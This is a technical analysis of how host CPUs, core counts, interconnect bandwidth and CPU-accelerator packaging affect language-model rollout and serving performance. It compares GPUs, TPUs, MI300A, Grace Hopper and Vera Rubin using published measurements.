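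However, the two machines also had different CPUs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the GPU. A rough calculation suggests that the GPU could explain most of the change. In a separate test with 128 simultaneous requests, the H200 was 2.8 times as fast as the other GPU on the coding workload. If the model's 62% share on the first set of problems shrank by that factor while tool time stayed the same, the tools would take 63% of the new total, close to the reported maximum. The same calculation for the second set gives only 48%. The CPU matters too. In the web workload, the summariser's share fell on the machine with the faster GPU, which could not have happened if only text generation had become faster.

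Raj and colleagues also found that CPU work slowed more than GPU work as the number of simultaneous tasks grew. When they doubled the number of coding requests from 64 to 128, the average Bash call took 1.53 times as long on the Intel processor and 1.94 times as long on Grace. Text generation on the GPUs took only 1.18 and 1.06 times as long. The 128 processes had to take turns on 64 or 72 cores. More cores would have reduced the waiting, whether they were in the same package or elsewhere.

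All these measurements come from serving, where finished models answer requests, and none of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. A larger model usually takes longer to generate each token on the same hardware, so tools take a smaller share of the time. Two of the researchers work at Intel, which benefits from evidence that CPUs matter, although the study also reports a workload in which the model dominates.

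*AgentCgroup* reports a similarly high figure for coding agents, with tool calls and start-up together taking 55% to 60% of the time needed to complete a task. The share was much lower in the training experiment by Gao and colleagues, where environment start-up and all other overheads added up to 23% of a step. Much of the difference may arise because *AgentCgroup* timed individual tasks, while Gao and colleagues timed training steps. An agent can spend most of its time waiting for tools without leaving the accelerator idle, as long as the accelerator has other agents to serve. Tool time for one agent is therefore a poor estimate of how much training would speed up with faster CPUs.

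### How much of a rollout is text generation?

Rollouts can take most of the time even when they have many more GPUs than training does. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench with eight GPUs for training and 32 for rollouts, and rollouts still accounted for 81.8% of the time. Training took about 164 seconds and a rollout about 4.5 times as long, or roughly 12 minutes. The percentage matches the rollout's share of the two durations added together, although the stages partly overlap in their system.

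A rollout includes both text generation and the environment, so not all of its time counts as CPU work. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rollouts took 91% of the time for mathematics tasks and 84% for coding tasks. In these tasks, the model wrote one response without interacting with an environment, so the rollout was essentially all generation. The study counted scoring separately, as a later stage.

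Zhu and colleagues do not divide the 81.8% between generation and the environment. They report that prefill took 26.5% of the time and decoding 73.5% during part of a rollout with a larger model. Those shares add up to 100%, so they cover only the time the GPUs spent generating text.

In a scaling experiment by Zhu and colleagues, doubling the rollout GPUs from 16 to 32 shortened rollouts by only 19%. If generation had taken all the time and divided perfectly among the GPUs, the reduction would have been 50%. Slow environments could explain part of the gap, but so could generation, because each group of GPUs has to read the model's weights for every new token, even when it is serving fewer attempts. Zhu and colleagues consider these weight reads the main reason.

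They also estimated that with unlimited rollout GPUs, so that no attempt shared one, a rollout would still take 216 seconds based on the average length of an attempt, compared with 164 seconds for training. The 216 seconds include generation, so the average attempt spent less than that on its environment. This is only a loose upper limit, and it does not cover the slowest attempts, which often determine when a batch is complete.

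Gao and colleagues used the same model, task source and type of GPU as the *PEARL* experiment, so their measurements allow a rough estimate of how its rollout time was divided. If all the time outside training in their successful steps belonged to the rollout, generation made up about 70% of the rollout, environment start-up 19% and other overheads 10%. Applying those proportions to the rollout's 81.8% of total time in the *PEARL* experiment gives about 57% of the total for generation, 16% for start-up and 9% for other overheads. The real environment share could be higher, because 32 GPUs were generating text and extra GPUs shorten only the generation. It could be lower if the sandboxes started faster or if other attempts kept the GPUs busy during the waits.

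## How does the host CPU hold back the accelerator during rollouts?

Text generation takes up most of a rollout's time, and the host CPU does part of that work. Even when the environments run on other servers, software on the host has to prepare each generation step and process the results. If the host falls behind, the accelerator waits, and a breakdown of rollout time may count that wait as text generation.

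### One turn from the host's side

Suppose a sandbox on another server has run the tests for an attempted bug fix. The sandbox sends the output over the network to the host, which adds it to the earlier conversation and converts the text into tokens. A scheduler on the host then picks the trajectories for the next batch and finds space for their KV caches. It sends this plan to the processes that control the individual accelerators, and each process launches its part of the model.

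*Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the host also has to act at least once for every token the model writes. Its tasks can include selecting the token from the model's output, checking whether the answer is complete and passing on tool calls. Once the model has written a full command, the host sends it to the sandbox and pauses the trajectory until the result arrives.

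Converting text into tokens takes longer as the conversation grows. Widely used serving programs convert the whole conversation again at every turn before they can look up the stored KV cache. If each of 40 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the host CPU converts 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 40,000 = 820,000 tokens, while the accelerator processes only the 40,000 new ones. In tests with long conversations and large batches, Chung and colleagues found that this conversion made up as much as 80% of the wait for the model's first token.

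Converting text to tokens on the host may slow rollouts less than everyday serving. Calculating the training update requires the exact tokens the model produced, so there is already a reason to store them. If the trainer sends those tokens back at the next turn instead of text, the host only has to convert the environment's latest output.

### Moving KV caches and weights

While a trajectory waits for its environment, the host can free space in HBM by copying the trajectory's KV cache to CPU memory and bringing it back later. Qwen3-8B, the model in the training experiments described earlier, has 36 layers, each of which stores keys and values for eight attention heads, with 128 numbers per head in each key and value. At two bytes per number, one token needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, so a trajectory of 32,000 tokens needs about 4.7 GB.

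A PCIe 5.0 connection carries about 64 GB per second, so the copy takes about 74 milliseconds each way. That is well worthwhile if the environment runs a test suite for 30 seconds, but not if it reads a file and answers within 20 milliseconds. A faster link would make the copy worthwhile for shorter waits. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) describes this as one purpose of Nvidia's Grace CPU, whose fast link lets the GPU use CPU memory as extra space for the KV cache. Outside TPU users still lacked a finished version of this feature in September 2026, when Ibarra and colleagues listed it among the remaining software work.

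New weights may also pass through the host. Gao and colleagues moved 61 GB of weights between clusters in 9.4 seconds. The same data would cross one PCIe 5.0 connection in about a second, so the network is the slower part of the route.

### How one late launch stalls a group

A large model usually runs across several accelerators, each of which computes part of every layer. They have to combine their partial results before any can continue, so a delay to one delays the others. In the invented example below, four accelerators each need 10 milliseconds for their part, but the process that launches work on the fourth waits 3 milliseconds for a free CPU core.

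| Time | Accelerators 1 to 3 | Accelerator 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Start computing | Idle, with no work launched |
| 3 ms | Computing | Starts computing |
| 10 ms | Finished, waiting for accelerator 4 | Computing |
| 13 ms | Combine results | Combines results |

Each accelerator does 10 milliseconds of useful work in 13 milliseconds, so it is idle 23% of the time. With chips twice as fast, the computation would take 5 milliseconds, but the launch would still be 3 milliseconds late, so the idle share would rise to 3/8, or 38%. In general, if h is the host's delay and a is the accelerator's computing time, the idle share is h / (h + a). It rises with a faster accelerator because a shrinks while h stays the same.

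Software can hide some of this delay by preparing the next step while the accelerators work on the current one. The accelerators then wait only when preparation takes longer than computation, and their idle time falls from h to h − a, or to zero if h is smaller than a. Faster accelerators also make the delay harder to hide. Three milliseconds of preparation fits within a 10-millisecond computation but not a 2-millisecond one.

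### What happens when GPUs have too few CPU cores

Chung and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology published their study in March 2026 and have since revised it. They ran language models on servers with eight Nvidia GPUs and 64 Intel CPU cores, using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, and limited how many cores it could use. They kept vLLM's usual optimisations switched on, including the overlap of preparation and computation.

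vLLM needs two more processes than there are GPUs. The smallest CPU allocation had one core fewer than the number of processes, for example five cores for four GPUs, and the largest had eight cores per GPU. For each allocation, the researchers sent a steady stream of background requests, some as long as 114,000 tokens, and timed separate test requests of about 2,800 tokens.

In the long-conversation tests, moving from the smallest allocation of CPU cores to an ample one cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. With some of the smallest allocations, no answer arrived within the 200-second limit. Even with one core per process, the wait was on average 2.63 times as long as with ample cores, because vLLM's tokenizer starts many threads of its own.

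When the researchers used 6 CPU cores instead of 32, matrix multiplications and other computations on the GPUs took the same time to within 1%, but exchanges between GPUs took 3.47 times as long because most of the GPUs were waiting for a late one. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a GPU as busy during such a wait, so an operator who relies on it could conclude that the system needs more GPUs when it needs more CPU cores.

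Adding CPU cores shortened the delays but did not eliminate them. Even with large core allocations, the host's work took an average of 46 to 73 milliseconds per step under load, up from 2 to 16. In the slowest 1% of cases it took 0.54 to 1.70 seconds, and extra cores roughly halved those delays. Chung and colleagues attribute the remaining delay to how the scheduler distributes its plan, because it can't send a new message until every GPU's process has read the last one. They also tried a faster program for converting text, which let the smallest allocation handle a load it previously couldn't, but the wait was still 2.13 times as long as with ample cores.

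The type of model mattered too. Qwen3 30B activates only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so the GPUs finish each step quickly. Serving this model overwhelmed the host at 2 to 4 requests per second, whereas Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all its parameters, could handle 8 to 16. The formula above predicts this when a is small. Many of the largest current models also activate only some of their parameters, so they may be more sensitive to a slow host than their size suggests.

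These request rates are realistic for a rollout. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, 128 coding attempts of 30 to 50 turns each would produce 3,840 to 6,400 requests over about 198 seconds of text generation. Spread over four servers with eight GPUs each, that would be roughly 5 to 8 requests per second per server. The real rate would vary because environments can finish in bursts and some of the GPUs were used for other work.

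Rollouts would not necessarily slow down by the same amount, though. The background requests were limited to one output token to isolate the effect of processing long inputs, while a rollout consists mostly of generating output. The main measure was also the time to the first token, and a long wait for one trajectory matters less in training as long as the accelerators have others to work on.

All the measurements come from Nvidia GPUs, Intel CPUs and vLLM. Chung and colleagues inspected the code of two other serving programs, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, and found that both distribute the schedule the same way, but did not measure the effect in either. They consider fewer than 4 to 8 cores per GPU risky. In records from two university clusters, they found jobs that used a single core for four or eight GPUs, but they say shortages are rare when one job has a whole server to itself.

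This kind of CPU shortage is cheap to fix without a new chip. The researchers calculate that adding 16 virtual CPUs, at $0.05 an hour each, to a cloud server with eight H100 GPUs would raise its hourly price of $55.04 by about 1.5%.

### Too few cores, slow cores or a slow link

A late host can have three causes, and putting the CPU closer to the accelerator addresses only one of them directly.

| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
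|---|---|---|
| Too few cores | Processes queue for a free core | More cores, in any location |
| Slow cores | A process takes too long even with a core to itself | Faster cores, in any location |
| Slow link | The host finishes on time, but the data arrive late | A faster or shorter link |

Most of the delay in the Georgia Tech tests came from the first cause. A launch normally takes microseconds, but Chung and colleagues say a heavily loaded CPU can stretch this to milliseconds. A shorter link can't reduce the time a process waits for a core.

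Core speed matters because some host work can't be divided. If one thread has to choose the next batch, the other cores can't speed up that step. Chung and colleagues cite an earlier study, *TaxBreak*, in which faster host CPUs reduced the overhead of coordinating the GPU by 10% to 29% and the total response time by up to 14%.

Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested core speed and core count separately in *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. They replayed recorded model answers for 39 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, on an Intel desktop processor, so every run used the same commands. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz made the CPU's part of a typical task 1.154 times as fast for one agent and 1.341 times as fast with eight agents running at once. For one agent, going from one core to four increased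 speed by less than 5%, and going from four to eight added almost nothing.

The gain from faster cores is small, given that their clock ran 2.2 times as fast. It implies that only about a quarter of CPU-side time depended on clock speed with one agent, and a little under half with eight. Adiletta and colleagues' figures include the time the commands themselves took as well as the host's own duties, and a desktop processor may behave differently from a server CPU.

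Nvidia's Grace CPU shows that a fast link does not make up for slow cores. Its link to the GPU carries 900 GB per second, counting both directions, yet Wong and Patel say Grace is slowing AI workloads in the GB200 and GB300 systems. They trace the problem to the core's branch predictor, which guesses which instructions will come next and performs badly when a program's code is spread over too many regions of memory.

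Google's Axion may share this weakness. All About Circuits reports that the version of Axion that hosts TPUs is based on Arm's Neoverse V2, the same core design that Grace uses. Wong and Patel do not report the problem on Axion, and Google can adapt its software to avoid it.

### What differs on a TPU

A TPU needs fewer launches than a GPU running one small operation at a time. Ibarra and colleagues report that the current public TPU version of vLLM captures each inference step as a graph of operations, which Google's XLA compiler turns into a reusable program. The host can then start a whole step at once. TPUs also exchange data over their own links rather than through the host.

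That removes some of the host's work, but probably not the part that caused the worst delays in the Georgia Tech tests. GPUs have a similar feature, CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of operations and replays it with one command. Chung and colleagues left it on throughout, but the CPU still had to start each replay, convert text, schedule requests and handle the new tokens. A TPU's host does the same work.

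A single late host can also delay a large group of TPUs if they all work on one copy of a model. According to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, a group of 64 Ironwood chips has 16 hosts. If each host is independently late in 1% of steps, at least one will be late in about 15% of steps (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

Direct evidence of host delays on TPUs is scarce. Ibarra and colleagues report that with 256 simultaneous requests, the Ironwood TPU took an average of 5.41 seconds to produce the first token, compared with 3.75 seconds for Nvidia's B200 GPU and 2.40 seconds for its B300. A slow host could have contributed, but so could slower computation or unfinished software, and the researchers did not separate these causes.

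Another of their results shows how easily someone could mistake a memory shortage for a slow host. Changing the KV cache layout doubled the number of blocks that fit in HBM. With 128 simultaneous requests, this cut the median wait for the first token by 95%, because requests no longer had to queue for cache space. More CPU cores would not have fixed that delay, although moving idle caches to CPU memory might have.

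XLA compiles programs for fixed sizes, so a small batch may have to be padded to run in a program built for a larger one. Ibarra and colleagues found that settings tuned for hundreds of requests wasted work when only four or eight were active. This can happen near the end of a synchronous rollout, when only the slowest trajectories are still running. The waste occurs on the TPU, so a better host would not remove it.

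### How Google changed the host

In their April 2026 account, Gupta and Mugazambi blamed the old host bottleneck on "data preparation latency" and wrote that Axion has enough computing power to handle complex preprocessing and orchestration without stalling the TPUs. Their description implies that the old hosts lacked computing power because they had too few cores, slow cores or both. They didn't report how long the TPUs used to wait, or whether this happened during reinforcement learning.

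Data preparation latency is a delay on the CPU, before the data reach a TPU. Gupta and Mugazambi treat the delay in moving data between TPUs as a separate problem, with its own remedies. The TPU 8i has a new network layout that reduces the longest route among 1,024 chips from 16 hops to 7, and a new on-chip unit that combines results faster. On-package CPU cores would not shorten the routes between TPUs.

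Google also appears to have doubled the number of CPUs per TPU. Wong and Patel count two x86 CPUs for every eight seventh-generation TPUs, or one for every four. ServeTheHome reports one Axion CPU for every two TPU 8i chips. These figures seem to fit Vahdat's statement that Google doubled the physical CPU hosts per server.

Google's own documentation points to a different starting ratio. The Ironwood virtual machine occupies a whole host, with four TPUs and 224 hardware threads on Intel's Emerald Rapids processors. The largest Emerald Rapids chip has 64 cores and 128 threads, so the host must have at least two CPUs for its four TPUs. The same reasoning gives these estimates for other generations:

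| TPU | Host CPU | TPUs per CPU | CPU cores per TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5p | Intel Sapphire Rapids | 2 | 26 |
| v6e (sixth generation) | AMD EPYC Genoa | 4 | 22.5 |
| Ironwood (seventh generation) | Intel Emerald Rapids | 2 | 28 |
| TPU 8i | Google Axion | 2 | 36 or 48 |

The core counts in the first three rows are Google Cloud's listed thread counts divided by two, at two threads per core. The last row assumes that the host is one of the Axion versions that Wong and Patel describe, which have 72 or 96 cores. If these estimates are right, the ratio of one CPU to four TPUs applies to the sixth generation, and the TPU 8i has as many CPUs per TPU as Ironwood but 29% to 71% more cores.

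The doubling Vahdat described could then mean that Google replaced each two-processor host with two separate hosts. That would fit his remark that Google used NUMA (non-uniform memory access) for isolation. In a NUMA system, each group of cores has its own nearby memory and takes longer to reach the rest. An Ironwood virtual machine has two such groups, according to Google Cloud. Running each program on the cores nearest its memory and TPUs avoids slower access between groups. Chung and colleagues suspected that such access was the cause when waits sometimes grew slightly at 64 cores, their largest allocation.

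By these estimates, even Ironwood has 28 CPU cores per accelerator, more than three times the upper end of the 4 to 8 cores per GPU that Chung and colleagues regard as the danger zone. A rollout on Ironwood is therefore unlikely to run severely short of cores if the host only has to coordinate it. If the host also ran the sandboxes, the 128 in the earlier example, at four cores each, would take up 16 cores per accelerator and leave 12 for everything else. Bursts of compiling and testing could then delay launches.

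Google has also tried to bypass the host for some transfers with TPUDirect RDMA, a TPU 8t feature that moves data between a TPU's HBM and the network cards without using the host's processor or memory. This could speed up the delivery of new weights, but Gupta and Mugazambi describe it only for the TPU 8t, and the TPU 8i is the chip meant for rollouts. The host also still has to handle scheduling and tool calls.

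Chip designers could go further and let the accelerator manage more of its own work. Chung and colleagues mention programs that keep running on the GPU and fetch new tasks from a queue, which avoids a separate launch for each step. They also note Nvidia's GPUs already contain a small control processor that might take over some of the host's coordination. A TPU with a similar processor could launch its own work without a full set of CPU cores in the package, but it would still need CPUs somewhere to run the environments.

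## What changes when CPU cores share the accelerator's package?

Moving CPU cores into the accelerator's package shortens the link between them. A shorter link can carry more data with less delay and less energy per bit, and it makes shared memory easier to build. The move does not add cores or make them faster, and a shortage of cores caused most of the host delays in the Georgia Tech tests. AMD and Nvidia already sell chips that couple CPUs and accelerators closely, and researchers have measured the benefits and drawbacks. Nearly all of the hardware they tested is older than 2026 and none of it is a TPU, so it offers a precedent for the reported hybrid TPU but does not show how one would perform.

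### Bandwidth

A link's bandwidth is its number of data wires times the rate of each wire. *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems* (Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues, 2024) describes NVLink-C2C, the link between Nvidia's Grace CPU and Hopper GPU. In each direction, it has ten groups of nine data signals, each carrying 40 gigabits per second, for a total of 10 × 9 × 40 = 3,600 gigabits, or 450 GB, per second. A PCIe 5.0 connection with 16 lanes at 32 gigabits per second each carries 64 GB per second.

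Dies in the same package can have many more wires between them than chips connected through a circuit board, because the contacts inside a package are smaller and closer together. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) gives 10 TB per second for the link between the two dies of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU.

Published figures often add the two directions together without saying so, which doubles the apparent speed. The table separates them.

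| Link | Location | Both directions | Each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | Between packages | 128 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | Between packages | 256 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C, Grace Hopper | Between packages on one board | 900 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| NVLink-C2C, Vera Rubin | Between packages on one board | 1.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Blackwell die-to-die link | Inside one package | 10 TB/s, counting method not stated | Not stated |

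The 1.8 TB per second for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, counts both directions. Wong and Patel call Grace's 900 GB per second bi-directional and say Vera's figure is double that. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* calls the link seven times as fast as PCIe 6.0, which matches 1.8 TB per second only if both directions are counted (7 × 256 GB = 1.79 TB).

However, each Vera CPU serves two Rubin GPUs. Wccftech's *nvidia vera rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists a link speed of 1.8 TB per second for one CPU and two GPUs together. If both GPUs use the link at once, each gets 450 GB per second in each direction, the same as the single GPU in Grace Hopper. Meanwhile, each GPU's memory bandwidth has risen from about 4 TB per second in Grace Hopper to 22 TB per second in Rubin, so the link speed per GPU has fallen from about 11% of memory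 bandwidth to 2%.

Real transfers approach these rates only when they are large. *Pie* (2024) measured 419 GB per second from the Grace CPU to the GPU and 371 GB per second in the other direction, but only accesses of more than 16 MB reached 95% of the available bandwidth. How software reserves memory matters even more. Khalilov and colleagues copied data from CPU memory to HBM at 416 GB per second when they had reserved the destination with Nvidia's own function, but the same copy command ran at 8.7 GB per second when they had reserved it with a general Linux function.

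A fast link would help most with idle KV caches. The 4.7 GB cache in the earlier example takes about 74 milliseconds to cross PCIe 5.0 each way. At the rates measured for *Pie*, it would take about 13 milliseconds to leave HBM and 11 to return, so moving it could be worthwhile during waits of a few tens of milliseconds, compared with 150 or more over PCIe 5.0.

Sharing a package would barely speed up messages between the model and its environment. The largest message Gao and colleagues recorded was 2.7 MB, which at full link speed takes about 42 microseconds over PCIe 5.0 and 6 over Grace Hopper's link. Their average transfer over the network took 20,000 microseconds. Running the sandboxes on CPUs anywhere in the accelerator's server would remove most of that time, even if those CPUs were in a separate package.

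### Latency and energy

Distance accounts for very little of the delay between a CPU and an accelerator. A signal crosses a metre of cable in about 5 nanoseconds, while starting an empty program on a GPU takes more than 2,000 nanoseconds. Most of that time is spent on software, packaging the request for the link, and work inside the two chips.

Vellaisamy, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Optimizing LLM Inference Workloads on CPU-GPU Coupled Architectures*, measured the launch time of an empty program on three systems. The launch took 2,261 nanoseconds with an AMD CPU and an A100 GPU, and 2,375 with Intel CPUs and an H100. Both of these systems connect the CPU and GPU by PCIe. Grace Hopper has a faster link but took 2,772 nanoseconds. Vellaisamy and colleagues suggest that its slower CPU cores or more complicated memory management could be responsible.

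A cryptography experiment measured a larger gain, but most of the transfer time was overhead. Liberati, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Portable Acceleration of Learning With Errors KEMs for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, timed a 4.1 MB transfer that took about 51 milliseconds on an A100 system with PCIe 4.0 and 9 milliseconds on Grace Hopper. Sending the data at the links' nominal speeds would have taken about 0.13 and 0.01 milliseconds, less than 1% of the measured time in both cases. Their program used a memory system that moves data between processors automatically, which may explain much of the overhead.

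Shared memory could let the CPU hand work to the accelerator faster. The CPU would write a request into memory, and a program already running on the accelerator would keep checking for it. On AMD's MI300A, a chip with CPU and GPU dies in one package, a memory access takes about 240 nanoseconds from a CPU core and up to 350 from the GPU. One write and one read would take roughly 600 nanoseconds, about 2 microseconds less than a normal launch. That would shorten a 10-millisecond generation step by 0.02%. GPU software that launches hundreds of small operations per step could gain more, but a TPU usually starts a whole step with one launch.

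Energy per bit falls because short wires take less energy to charge and don't need such powerful transmitters. At 1 picojoule per bit, a link uses 1 watt for every terabit per second it carries. As an illustration with round numbers, assume a link across a board needs 10 picojoules per bit and one inside a package needs 1. Even at 10 picojoules per bit, a PCIe 5.0 connection at full bandwidth in one direction would use only about 5 watts. At Blackwell's 10 TB per second, the link would use 800 watts at 10 picojoules per bit and 80 watts at 1. Lower energy per bit therefore matters mainly because it makes very high bandwidth practical.

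Sharing a package would save little of the energy used to move data during a rollout. At 10 picojoules per bit, moving a 4.7 GB KV cache once takes about 0.4 joules, which a 550-watt chip uses in less than a millisecond.

### MI300A: one package and one memory

The closest precedent is MI300A, because it has CPU cores inside the accelerator's package. *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs* (Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues, 2025) describes six GPU dies with 228 compute units, the GPU's basic processing blocks, and three CPU dies with 24 cores. The CPU and GPU dies share eight stacks of HBM, which provide 128 GB at a peak of 5.3 TB per second. The El Capitan supercomputer has 44,544 of these chips.

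MI300A has 228 compute units. Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's performance-modelling paper gives 304, but that is the figure for MI300X, a related AMD product without CPU cores. Their later paper, *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026), gives 228 for MI300A.

AMD's MI300A has 24 CPU cores but a quarter fewer GPU compute units than MI300X. According to *FinGraV* (2024), MI300X has eight GPU dies, stacked in pairs on four larger base dies that handle memory and communication. MI300A has the same four base dies, but one of them carries three CPU dies in place of two GPU dies.

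MI300A puts CPU cores and a GPU in the same package, and its advantage is that the GPU can read whatever the CPU has written without waiting for a copy. But Wahlgren and colleagues measured at most 208 GB per second between the CPU cores and HBM, about 4% of HBM's peak, while the GPU reached 3.5 to 3.6 TB per second. Grace, a CPU in a separate package, has its own memory with a peak of 500 GB per second.

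When the CPU and GPU have separate memories, a program usually keeps the same data in two buffers and copies between them. On MI300A, both processors can use one buffer. Wahlgren and colleagues rewrote six scientific programs to use a single buffer, and four of them needed 10% to 44% less memory at their peak. The other two needed the same amount as before. One of those prepares data on the CPU while the GPU works on the previous batch, so it still needs two buffers to keep the processors from overwriting each other's data.

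The time savings depended on how much copying a program had done. Removing the copies cut the time for one program's main computation by 35% and its total time by 19%. In another program, copying had taken up most of the main computation, so removing it cut that computation's time by 86%. The total time hardly changed, however, because most of it went to reading and writing files. Similarly, a faster handover between host and accelerator would barely shorten a rollout that spends most of its time generating text and starting sandboxes.

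Developers also have to change their software to benefit. An unmodified program on MI300A still copies data from one part of HBM to another, by default at no more than 58 GB per second, which is slower than one direction of PCIe 5.0. GPU memory speed also depends on how a program reserves memory. The GPU read and wrote at up to 3.6 TB per second with AMD's preferred function, but at no more than 1.9 TB per second with the standard one for CPU programs. One of the six programs ran its main computation much more slowly after the change because the GPU had to stop repeatedly while the system mapped memory for it.

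### Grace Hopper and Vera Rubin: two packages and two memories

Nvidia keeps the CPU and GPU in separate packages and joins them with NVLink-C2C, a coherent link. *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) contrasts this design with MI300A because Nvidia's CPU and GPU memories remain physically separate, even though either processor can address both.

| | MI300A | Grace Hopper | Vera Rubin |
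|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | 24 | 72 | 88 |
| GPUs | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CPU and GPU in one package | Yes | No | No |
| HBM | 128 GB, shared | 96 or 144 GB | 576 GB |
| Separate CPU memory | None | Up to 480 GB | Up to 1.5 TB |
| CPU memory bandwidth | 208 GB/s, measured | 500 GB/s, peak | 1.2 TB/s, peak |

Separate CPU and GPU memories are more useful than a single shared memory for storing idle KV caches. Grace's memory has room for about 100 caches of 4.7 GB each, while MI300A has no other memory in the package to hold them. Wahlgren and colleagues point out more generally that separate host memory lets a GPU work with more data than its own memory can hold.

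Caches still have to return to HBM before the model continues, because the model reads the whole cache for every new token. Each read would take about 10 milliseconds over Grace Hopper's link, compared with 1.2 milliseconds from HBM. Coherence lets a program read the cache in place, but copying it first is normally better if the program needs the same data more than once.

Nvidia offers one eight-GPU version of Rubin with either its own Vera CPUs or ordinary x86 processors as hosts, so it does not treat the coherent link as essential for every customer.

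### What shared memory adds

A coherent link needs extra messages to keep the processors' copies of data consistent. Before a CPU core changes a block of data (64 bytes in Grace Hopper), it takes ownership of the block and the hardware marks other copies as out of date, so the next processor to read the block gets the new version.

This traffic slows both processors when they keep changing the same few blocks. Wahlgren and colleagues had MI300A's CPU and GPU increment randomly chosen counters in a shared list. With about 1,000 counters and enough GPU threads, the CPU ran at 11% to 25% of its solo speed, and the GPU fell to as little as 79% of its own. With about a million whole-number counters, the processors rarely collided, and both ran about as fast as they did alone. Software for a rollout could avoid most such collisions by giving each request its own block, since the host and the accelerator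 mostly take turns.

Competition for memory bandwidth is harder to avoid because it affects programs that share no data. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested DGX Spark, a small Nvidia computer whose CPU and GPU dies share a package and memory. While the GPU generated text, robotics and data-retrieval programs on the CPU took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did alone. On a server whose H200 GPU had its own HBM, text generation did not slow the same programs.

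The CPU programs slowed down even though three of them together averaged only 18.7 GB per second, about 7% of the memory's nominal bandwidth. A GPU keeps thousands of memory requests in progress, so the CPU's few requests wait among them. Restricting text generation to a sixth of the GPU's processing blocks barely helped.

If sandboxes slowed down that much, correct answers would start to time out. The 50-second test suite in the earlier example would take 85 to 125 seconds, well past its 60-second limit. The slowdown would probably be smaller on a TPU. DGX Spark's memory provides 273 GB per second, about a twentieth of MI300A's peak. The robotics programs also read a lot of data, whereas some test suites work mostly from CPU caches. Chip designers can also reserve memory bandwidth for the CPU, a feature DGX Spark lacks. More bandwidth alone would not remove the problem, though, because text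 generation tends to use as much as it can get.

Liberati and colleagues report memory contention on MI300A itself, but their evidence is weak. Their cryptography test took 115 seconds on MI300A, compared with 85 on MI300X, 97 on the older A100 and 60 on Grace Hopper. The two main GPU computations took 1.38 times as long on MI300A as on MI300X. Because the two AMD chips have the same GPU design and peak memory bandwidth, Liberati and colleagues attribute this slowdown to CPU work competing for HBM.

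MI300X also has 1.33 times as many compute units, which could account for nearly all the difference. Liberati and colleagues rule this out because memory speed limits the computation, but a GPU with fewer units may also keep fewer memory requests in progress. A slowdown of 1.38 also means the GPU lost about 28% of its speed, or nearly 1 TB per second if it had been using 3.5 TB per second. Wahlgren and colleagues could get the CPU cores to draw only 0.2 TB per second. Contention can reduce the GPU's bandwidth by more than the CPU cores use, but it probably explains only part of the gap. Running the GPU computations with the CPU cores idle would show how much.

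Memory capacity is a firmer limit. At the peak density of DeepSeek's servers, MI300A's 24 cores would run 312 sandboxes, which would need about 206 GB of memory. That is far more than the chip's entire HBM, even before counting the model and its KV caches.

### Language models on coupled systems

Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a fast CPU link speeds up language models. They compared Grace Hopper with the two PCIe systems on four small models of 110 million to 1.24 billion parameters. They measured the time to process 512-token requests (the prefill stage) at different batch sizes, meaning the number of requests the GPU handles at once.

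| Model and batch size | Grace Hopper compared with Intel and H100 | Grace Hopper compared with AMD and A100 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, batch of 1 | 2.8 times as long | 1.9 times as long |
| BERT, batch of 8 | 1.7 times as long | 1.5 times as long |
| BERT, batch of 64 | 1.6 times as fast | 2.4 times as fast |
| Llama 3.2 1B, batch of 16 | 1.9 times as fast | 2.7 times as fast |

With small batches, the GPU finished each operation before the CPU launched the next one. Vellaisamy and colleagues attribute the longer times to the Grace CPU's slower individual cores and possibly less mature software. Launch time alone can't explain the gap, because Grace Hopper took only 17% longer than the Intel system to start an empty program. The CPU also had to run the rest of the software that prepares each operation.

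The CPU was the bottleneck for BERT and a similar model up to a batch size of about 32 on Grace Hopper, compared with about 8 on the PCIe systems. This is partly because Grace Hopper's GPU finishes each batch faster, so the same host delay matters more.

The gains at large batch sizes are poor evidence that closer coupling helps, because the systems used different GPUs. According to Khalilov and colleagues, the PCIe version of the H100 has 114 processing blocks and 2 TB per second of memory bandwidth. Grace Hopper's GPU has 132 blocks and at least 4 TB per second. Twice the bandwidth could account for much of Grace Hopper's speedup over the H100 system, even if both had used an ordinary PCIe link.

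The losses with small batches would probably be smaller on a TPU, because it needs far fewer launches than the systems in Vellaisamy and colleagues' study, which mostly launched operations one at a time. Larger models also give the CPU more time to prepare the next operation. For Llama, the largest model in the study, Grace Hopper was no slower than the PCIe systems even with a single request. Slow cores could still matter near the end of a rollout, when batches are small.

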